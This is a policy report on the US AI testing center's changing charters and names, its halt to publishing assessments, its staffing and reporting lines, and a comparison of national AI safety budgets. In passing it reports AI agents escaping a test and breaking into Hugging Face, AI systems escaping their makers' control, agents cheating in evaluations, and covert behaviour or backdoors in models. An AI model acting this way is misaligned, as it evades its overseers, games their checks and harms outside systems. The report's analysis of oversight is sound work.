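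Outside commentators disagreed about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie, writing on behalf of an advocacy group, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) thought the emphasis had moved from safety to secure innovation, and found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory because he promised both to hold AI to national security standards and to free innovators from them.

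### Six tasks

The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* serves as the 2025 charter. It makes the center industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and research on commercial AI, and sets six tasks:

1. develop guidelines for the security of AI systems, and help industry write voluntary standards
2. sign voluntary agreements with companies and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons"
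3. compare American AI with that of adversaries, and follow the adoption of foreign systems
4. look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI, including backdoors and covert malicious behaviour
5. coordinate with defence, energy, homeland security, science and intelligence officials
6. oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, and secure American dominance of international standards.

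The first task mainly concerns attacks on AI, and the second concerns misuse. Social harm appears only as foreign influence. The fourth task comes closest to system risk, because a test for covert behaviour could catch a model that hides what it is doing. But the task covers only adversaries' models, and its wording suggests behaviour that a foreign company planted on purpose. Under the fourth task, the center would not have to check whether an American model had learned to deceive its developer during training.

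Staff could still argue that the second task covers loss of control, since "such as" leaves the list open. In 2025 the word "demonstrable" made that argument difficult, because sceptics could say that nobody had demonstrated an AI escaping its operators. That became hard to claim after OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The same wording may therefore permit more work on loss of control now than when Lutnick issued the charter.

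| | AI Safety Institute, 2023–2024 | CAISI, June 2025 | CAISSI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the charter | Commerce Department announcement, alongside a presidential order | Statement by the commerce secretary | NIST web page |
| Misuse | Weapons and cyberattacks | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | Same |
| System risk | Evasion of human control, in the order | Not named, except covert behaviour in adversaries' AI | Same |
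| Attack on AI | Standards for security | Guidelines for security; flaws in adversaries' AI | Same |
| Social harm | Individual rights; synthetic content | Foreign influence | Same |

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the page that carried the charter in November 2026, repeats all six tasks with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other substantive change is that "NIST staff" replaces two references to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. The fifth task still refers to the "Department of Defense", although the administration now calls it the Department of War. Whoever made the edits seems to have replaced one term without reconsidering what the center should do.

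### How the center got its third name

The second renaming followed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which Trump signed on 29 September 2026. In it, he told executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". He had tried out the name at the United Nations a week earlier, then let his social media followers choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that "super" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes.

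The center's new name was in use by 12 October, when it appeared in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). No separate order or law seems to have made the change, so the name probably dates from the preceding two weeks. Trump's instruction required only a change of letters, which would have produced a "Center for SI Standards and Innovation". Officials also put "innovation" ahead of "standards", which kept the acronym almost intact.

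The legal meaning did not change, because the order defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever federal law already defines as AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set, including a spam filter. But in the AI field, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical system that surpasses people at almost everything, which is the kind of system that writers on loss of control have worried about most. The center's charter does not mention controlling such a system.

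Some supporters of the new term use it more narrowly than the government does. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, renamed its AI programme in November. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, Hammond reserves "Super Intelligence" for persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts in several ways, and classes spam filters and chess engines as mere AI. A charter that used this definition would focus much more on system risk than the present one does.

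### Did "SI" replace "AI"?

The term "Super Intelligence" (SI) replaced "AI" in most new federal communications, but not in law and not consistently. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of SI to Congress.

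NIST complied quickly. It last changed its topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), the day after Trump signed the order, though the page still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old name. On its *Super Intelligence* page, the National Science Foundation now calls itself a major funder of "SI research". The White House has also applied the new term to earlier policy. The government website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* lists an order from July 2025, more than a year before the term became official, as "The American SI Stack".

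Other departments mix "Super Intelligence" (SI) with "AI". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes a State Department page that calls an initiative its flagship effort on Super Intelligence and then uses "AI" four times. The Energy Department announced awards for SI in science, but six of the 12 projects had "AI" in their names. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", and Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, predicted that Congress would not adopt the new term for ordinary AI.

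The change creates a false trend in word counts. A search of federal documents for "AI safety" will probably find fewer examples after September 2026, even if officials discuss the subject just as often. Because existing grants are exempt, a project can also keep its old title while the agency funding it describes the same money as spending on SI.

### Testing for hackers

The presidential order that did most to shape testing in 2026 came four months before the new vocabulary. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The word "safety" does not occur in it. He gave officials 60 days to set up two things:

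- **A classified test of cyber capabilities.** The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
- **A voluntary framework for access.** Developers can let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

Trump ruled out any compulsory licence or approval for new models. His order does not name CAISI. NIST's director takes part only as the Commerce Department's representative in a group that the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead.

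Because the threshold depends on hacking ability, it would not cover a model that deceives its operators but is poor at finding software flaws. The test is still of some use against loss of control, because the models best able to escape may often be the ones that cross a cyber threshold. The agents that reached Hugging Face, for example, had to break into a computer system to get there. However, the order covers only capability, and it is easier to detect that a model could break out than to find out whether it would.

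The section on crime has a similar gap. Trump told prosecutors to prioritize cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers. This fits a criminal who directs an agent at a hospital, but it fits much less well when an agent attacks a computer that nobody told it to attack.

The 60 days ended on 1 August. The administration has not published the testing framework that followed that month, so outsiders cannot check which risks it covers or what happens when a model does badly. Reuters reports that the center has a part in it. Officials may have good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train their models on them, but that reason does not apply to the list of risks or the rules for acting on a result.

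### The center keeps testing and stops publishing

CAISI's published work in its first year followed its charter closely. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. It later assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI also went beyond the risks named in the charter with a post on its research blog about AI agents that cheat in evaluations, a system risk that affects American models as well as foreign ones.

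*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reported that the administration had barred the center from publishing its model assessments in June. A month earlier, the Commerce Department had removed the part of its website that described testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without giving a reason. The timing of the ban is slightly uncertain because the center published an assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which was released on 16 June. That assessment must have come out in late June or afterwards, so either the ban began after it or the ban did not apply to every Chinese model.

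Two people familiar with the center told Transformer that it continued to test frontier models much as it had under Biden. Although the center had dropped "safety" from its name, it still had a head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment. In September the White House still wanted American agencies to review new models before the British institute did.

The administration placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, and the center appears to have tested the technology days before the models went offline. Transformer found that the results had little effect on a decision that presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders were fighting over. In their published accounts of those models and of GPT-5.6, Anthropic and OpenAI credited the British institute with finding several weaknesses but did not credit the American center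 with finding any.

The names had little effect on some of the work, including a project with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. In February 2025, Scale agreed to develop evaluations with what was then the AI Safety Institute. The agreement stayed in place through two renamings, and its first product came out in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on them. The best were right about 67% of the time, and models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question might be dangerous.

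The government chose chemistry, a subject named in both Biden's order and Lutnick's later charter, but Scale published the results. The halt may therefore affect the center's own findings more than its partners', which gives a private company some control over what the public learns from a joint project.

### Who the staff answer to

In April 2026 the White House removed the center's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

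In October, Reuters relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House. They would answer to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whom Lutnick had reportedly invited six months earlier to help manage the center. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. On 8 November, the Associated Press (AP), citing two former officials, reported that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' version of the AP article, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the center still had no permanent director and that members of Congress had been asking since August why its reports had stopped.

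None of this required a new charter. The fifth task in both versions lists Kratsios's office among several bodies the center should coordinate with. Under the informal arrangement, the office has become closer to a supervisor than a partner.

Critics told the AP that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money than its $10 million a year. Both could happen, because advisers who can ignore a report from NIST may pay attention to one from an office closer to the president, while testers whose boss is responsible for promoting American AI have a reason to soften bad news about it.

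In October Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*), under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. He also asked his science advisers for a report on risks. In September, after reports that AI systems had escaped their makers' control, he had asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The administration has not explained how it will check whether they comply.

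### The bill to put the center into law

Congress could make the center harder to sideline. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee advanced in June 2026, would write the center's present duties into law and allow a modest increase in its budget. A commerce secretary, who can now change the center's charter with a press release, could not change those duties without Congress.

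The bill also calls for a study of whether to move the center out of NIST. Transformer reports that some members of the House Science Committee have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department's job of promoting growth can conflict with testing for safety. Moving the center would probably matter more than renaming it again. The center would be close to national laboratories and supercomputers at the Energy Department, while at the War Department it would have more reason to concentrate on weapons and foreign rivals.

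A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would have the center license private auditors and require frontier companies to employ one. The companies would not have to follow the auditors' advice. The draft's limits on state AI laws put off most Democrats, and its sponsors have tried to pass parts of it separately.

Putting the current duties into law would also preserve their omissions. A statute that copied Lutnick's six tasks would protect work on cyberattacks and chemical weapons, but work on loss of control would depend on whether managers read "such as" to include it. The statute would restart publication only if Congress made publication one of the duties.

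### Two meanings of human control

American officials spoke of controlling AI more freely in diplomacy than in the center's charter. After a summit in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

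The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave a narrower account, saying the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement from the talks contained this. In November 2024, by contrast, Biden and Xi agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their official accounts.

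Bessent's version limits what governments do with AI. An army could comply fully, with an officer approving every strike, while a laboratory in the same country lost control of a model during training. The Chinese wording is broad enough to cover both cases, but it commits nobody to a test or a deadline. Neither version is easy to reconcile with Kratsios's September speech to the UN Security Council, where he opposed new international bodies that might hold back innovation. The incident channel may prove more useful than the statements if the two governments use it to report models that misbehave as well as attacks by people.

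### Wording, politics or publication?

The halt to publication changed the center's visible work more than either new name did. In June 2026 the center had the same name and the same six tasks as a year earlier, when it was free to publish, so a change in wording cannot explain the halt. The second renaming came that autumn, but the center's tasks stayed the same and the chemistry project continued.

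The effect of the first renaming is harder to judge. The 2025 charter turned the center towards foreign models and dropped individual rights, and the center's published work reflects both changes. But the same new government wrote the charter, chose the directors and set the policy on China, so the charter's wording may not have caused the shift. The best evidence that wording mattered is the March 2025 agreement, which removed fairness from what partners were expected to contribute. As in Britain, the government dropped bias as a topic through an explicit instruction, and the American instruction came before the institute was renamed.

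There were also political reasons for the halt, the dismissal of Burns and the informal reporting line. Politics seems to have reduced the center's independence and influence more than the amount of testing. Some secrecy would be normal under any president, and the British institute also withholds much of its work on misuse. Unlike the center, though, it still publishes on loss of control, where the findings are less likely to help an attacker.

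The blog post on cheating and Christiano's job suggest that work on system risk continued until at least the summer of 2026, even after it was removed from the charter. Outsiders cannot tell whether this work has grown since the July break-in or been replaced by the NSA's tests for hacking, because the center's assessments and the August framework are still secret.

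## Budgets and staff compared across countries

ABC News reported in November 2026 that the American center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. These two sums are fairly easy to compare because each covers one year and funds a body that tests advanced AI models. Other governments' figures often cover several years, or a whole national AI programme in which safety is a small part.

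The British figures below come from the AI Security Institute and from the *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* of DSIT, the science department to which the institute belongs. The American figures are from Roll Call and the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. The Canadian sum is from OMFIF's *National approaches to AI safety diverge in focus*, a 2024 comparison of the first institutes. Onunwa and Shehu (2025) collected the African figures in *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025*.

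| Country and body | One year's money | Several years, or period not stated | Staff | Risks named in the charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom: AI Security Institute | £66m | £240m, 2026–27 to 2029–30 | Over 100 technical staff | Misuse, system risk including loss of control, some social harm |
| United States: CAISSI | Up to $10m, or about $15m with a loan, fiscal 2026 | – | – | Misuse, attack on AI, foreign influence |
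| Canada: AI Safety Institute | – | C$50m, listed in 2024 | – | Misuse, system risk |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Not disclosed in 2024 | – | About 30 in 2025, with a target of 200 | Social harm, attack on AI, malfunction |
| European Union: AI Office | – | – | – | Misuse, loss of control, social harm |
| Australia: AI Safety Institute | – | – | – | Any risk from models or their use |
| South Korea: AI safety institute | – | – | – | Any risk to life, body or property |
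| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | – | – | – | No definition of safety |
| India: IndiaAI Safety Institute | – | – | – | Mainly social harm; national guidelines add loss of control |
| Brazil: national AI plan | – | R$103m for regulation and governance, 2024–2028 | – | Mainly social harm |
| Ethiopia: AI institute | 1.13bn birr ($7.7m), July 2025 budget | – | – | Money for AI in general |
| Kenya: AI strategy | – | KSh152bn ($1.1bn), to 2030 | – | Money for AI in general |
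| Mauritius: Public Sector AI Programme | Rs25m, 2025–26 | – | – | Money for AI in general |
| Senegal: AI strategy | – | CFA26bn ($46m), 2024–2028 | – | Money for AI in general |
| South Africa: digital and AI research | R98.5m, 2025–26 | R484m, including the 2025–26 sum | – | Money for AI in general |
| Zambia: AI regulation and training | – | K8m ($335,000) | – | Money for rules, training and awareness |

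A dash marks a gap in the comparison. It does not mean that a government spends nothing or keeps the figure secret.

The British staff figure covers only technical specialists, while the Japanese one apparently covers everybody. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at the American center at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, $10 million would pay for at most about 28 people, and $15 million for about 43, if nothing were spent on computers.

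The British institute's £66 million budget does not include one of its main advantages, priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing power. A foreign institute with the same amount but no such access would have to spend part of that budget on computing.

### What the American center's tasks would cost

IFP took the tasks in Lutnick's 2025 charter, added those in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and estimated the staff, computing and contracts that each would need. It consulted members of leading evaluation organisations and looked at staffing in bodies such as the British institute. A limited center that could run basic tests and write baseline standards would need $26 million a year, while one that carried out all the tasks would need $84 million. The largest item is developing tests and standards, at $24.6 million, followed by running the tests and monitoring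 AI worldwide, at $13.7 million.

In fiscal 2026 the center had about $15 million, or 18% of the larger sum. Congress appropriated up to $10 million, and the other $5 million was half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. The loan's terms were narrower than the center's charter and included assessing models' dual-use capabilities and helping federal agencies adopt AI securely. Those terms are probably a better guide than the center's name to how it spent that $5 million.

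Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors the bill to put the center into law, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. His figure is similar to the estimate from IFP, which has a reason to estimate high because it wants the center to have more money.

Obernolte's bill would authorise far less, $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032. In June 2026 he offered an amendment to raise this to $100 million, then withdrew it, conceding that nobody could yet know exactly how much the center needs. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on the number of technical experts it could hire. The bill would rename the center the Center for AI Security and Innovation. If Congress doubled the center's money while also putting "security" in its name, it would be very hard to tell whether the word had contributed to the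 increase.

The administration has also asked to raise the center's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027 (NIST, 2026; IFP gives the request as $27 million). ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts* reports that the same request would cut funding for NIST as a whole by 55%.

NIST said the increase was meant to speed up innovation, widen the use of American AI abroad and achieve dominance over foreign competitors. The center's five priorities in March 2026 were similar: adoption at home, adoption abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection of American AI from adversaries (NIST presentation, 2026). Staff could study loss of control as part of secure deployment, but none of the priorities requires it.

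IFP's full-sized center would collaborate with researchers on controlling AI models and understanding their inner workings. The limited version would have no staff to spare for joint work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and would probably do less of this kind of research overall. A modest budget increase might not pay for any such work.

The American figures fit poorly with the theory that a charter brings funding. Lutnick gave the center a long list of tasks in June 2025, but Congress then appropriated less than an eighth of what IFP estimates the full list of duties would cost.

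### Britain's £500 million

On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office announced that the Budget had put "another £500 million" into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. This was on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets for several years. The total therefore includes money both for a laboratory that studies whether models could escape and for schools' defences against hackers.

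The separate announcements are more informative. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) contains four security items. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reports that the chancellor, John Healey, added two more on Budget day, 28 October.

| Item | Sum | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | Biological threats, including misuse of AI |
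| AI Security Institute (additional money) | £120m | Misuse, system risk, some social harm |
| Centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure | £70m | Cyberattacks |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m | Cyberattacks |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | AI agents operating outside their intended controls |
| Cyber security for hospitals, schools and councils | £24m | Cyberattacks |

The six items add up to £479 million, close enough to £500 million to suggest that Burnham meant them. But the November statement did not mention biosecurity, the largest item, and the other five total only £314 million. The Treasury has not linked the six items to the £500 million in either announcement, so the match may be a coincidence.

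If these are the right items, the share for system risk is 8% (£40 million of £479 million) when only the new agent unit is counted, and 33% when all of the AI Security Institute's extra money is included. The 33% figure is probably too high, because the institute also works on hacking and biological weapons. The 8% figure could also be too high, because the agent unit may have to deal with agents that criminals have hijacked, which would be an attack on AI rather than a system risk.

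More detailed accounts would help, but some of the money would still be impossible to divide between safety and security. A stronger firewall at a hospital keeps out human intruders and may also keep out an AI agent that has escaped from a laboratory. The National Cyber Shield could add to system risk, because the AI agents it will use to defend networks could malfunction.

The Treasury also gave no period for the security items, although it put research on AI and jobs at £10 million "per year". The AI Security Institute's £240 million settlement averages £60 million a year. If the additional £120 million is spread over three years, that average would rise to £100 million for those years. If the institute receives it all in one year, that year's budget would be £180 million.

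Officials may have reached the earlier £200 million by rounding down the institute's settlement, which DSIT and Civil Service World's *Spending Review* both give as £240 million, or they may have meant something else. The £200 million and the £500 million add up to £700 million, but this is a different sum from the "more than £700m" in Koopman's article. That figure came from the October Budget alone and included support for British technology companies.

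OpenAI and Anthropic will give the new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice what the government is spending on it. The credits may cost the companies much less than their face value.

### Safety as a share of a larger programme

Comparing rich and poor countries by the share of a programme's budget that goes to safety can be misleading. Brazil's plan allocates 0.45% of its money to regulation and governance. The British institute's £240 million is 0.41% of its department's £58.5 billion research budget for the same four years. Brazil is slightly ahead by this measure, although of the two, only Britain has a laboratory that tests frontier models.

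The British share is very different when measured against another budget. Civil Service World describes the same £240 million as part of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which makes it 12%. Both percentages are correct, but the first compares the institute with all the research the department pays for, including quantum computing and medicine, and the second with a programme for AI.

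The same caution applies to India. The share of the IndiaAI Mission's budget allocated to "Safe and Trusted AI" depends partly on how much the Mission spends on computing infrastructure, which is expensive. Suppose a government spends 10 million on safety and 990 million on computers, so that safety receives 1%. If it then doubles its spending on computers, the share for safety falls to about 0.5%, even though spending on safety hasn't changed.

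A low share could still indicate something about a government's priorities, but not how much priority it gives to system risk, because neither India's pillar nor Brazil's budget line separates work on models that evade their operators from work on biased models.

### African strategies and their budgets

Onunwa and Shehu reviewed AI policy in 20 African countries as of October 2025. More than half had published or drafted a national strategy, but only a fraction had attached budgets, laws or monitoring. Few had dedicated AI budgets covering several years. Most depended on donors or on general technology budgets, which officials can easily divert.

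Egypt's and Nigeria's AI strategies have no budget lines, though Egypt's suggests sources of finance. Ghana's has a timetable but no financing plan. Two UN bodies and three technology companies (Meta, Google and Microsoft) provided $3.5 million for the initial rollout of Nigeria's strategy in 2024. Companies that help fund a strategy may be less keen to fund audits of their own products.

None of the African sums in the table is a budget for testing whether AI is safe. Kenya's KSh152 billion is among the largest AI budgets on the continent, but most of it is for infrastructure. Ethiopia's AI institute received $7.7 million in the July 2025 budget, 42% more than the year before and about three-quarters of what Congress gives the American center. But the institute's job is to build AI tools, such as software that detects breast cancer or processes Ethiopian languages.

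The closest item to safety spending is Zambia's K8 million ($335,000) for regulatory frameworks, training and awareness. This is slightly less than the annual cost of one technical employee at the American center.

The wording of the strategies is a poor guide to these budgets. Iluobe and Selvan gave Nigeria's strategy their highest rating for safety, yet it has no budget lines. They rated Senegal's low, but it is fully costed at $46 million over five years. Most of that money is for research, innovation and entrepreneurship, so Senegal does not necessarily spend more on safety than Nigeria. Its officials did more of the financial planning, which may depend more on the strength of the finance ministry and the size of the state than on how anyone defines safety.

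### Does naming loss of control bring more money?

If wording directs money, governments that name loss of control in their official texts should spend more on it. Britain and the United States seem to fit this pattern. Britain names loss of control, and its institute has about eight times as much money as the American one, whose charter does not mention it.

The funding gap between the American and British institutes predates the difference in wording. In 2024, when Biden's order still listed the evasion of human control as a danger, OMFIF put the American institute's funding at $10 million and the British institute's initial investment at £100 million. In fiscal 2026, after loss of control had been dropped from the charter, American funding had barely changed, with an appropriation of up to $10 million.

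Britain's figures are less clear. UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a ministerial statement of 24 February 2025, set out the institute's new role, and the Spending Review later that year gave it £240 million over four years. That averages £60 million a year, slightly below the £66 million a year on the institute's website, though the two figures may not cover the same costs. OMFIF does not give a period for the initial £100 million, so there is no good annual figure from before the renaming, and a moderate rise or fall in 2025 would not be visible. The obvious increase, the extra £120 million, came 20 months after the renaming.

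Totals also don't show changes within an institute. If the American center had moved $2 million from studying deception to evaluating Chinese models, its appropriation would be the same.

Official definitions can direct private spending, which a comparison of public budgets would miss. The EU's wording, for example, directly requires companies that sign its Code of Practice to test their models for loss of control, and the companies pay for the tests themselves.

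Wealth complicates any comparison between rich and poor countries. Kenya could take loss of control as seriously as Britain does and still be unable to afford a laboratory that tests frontier models. But wealth cannot explain the gap between Britain and the United States, because the United States is richer and spends less. IFP calculates that the American center would receive $850 million a year if it got the same share of government spending as the British institute. That is 57 times the center's funding in fiscal 2026.

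The presence of AI companies could raise or lower budgets. A government with frontier developers in its country has more to test and may get access more easily. It also faces more lobbying and may decide to leave testing to the companies. But companies may also lobby for more funding. ABC News reported that OpenAI asked American policymakers to give the center more funding and support. A company may prefer one well-funded federal tester to many state regulators, or want a government that understands its products.

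Recent incidents make the British increase of 2026 especially hard to interpret. On 12 October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) named loss of control as a danger to essential services and announced work on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. Sixteen days later, the Budget included £40 million for a unit to do much the same work. The announcement came before the funding, but OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and that could explain both. The Treasury had also probably settled most of the Budget before 12 October.

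According to IFP, US officials prepared the fiscal 2027 request before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so neither those models nor the July break-in can explain it. NIST's emphasis on foreign competitors suggests that rivalry with China was a stronger motive.

Even with complete accounts, ten governments would be too few to separate the effect of wording on budgets from the effects of wealth, companies and incidents. A yearly count of staff in the British institute's control and alignment teams and in its misuse teams would show much more directly whether the institute's work had moved toward or away from system risk.
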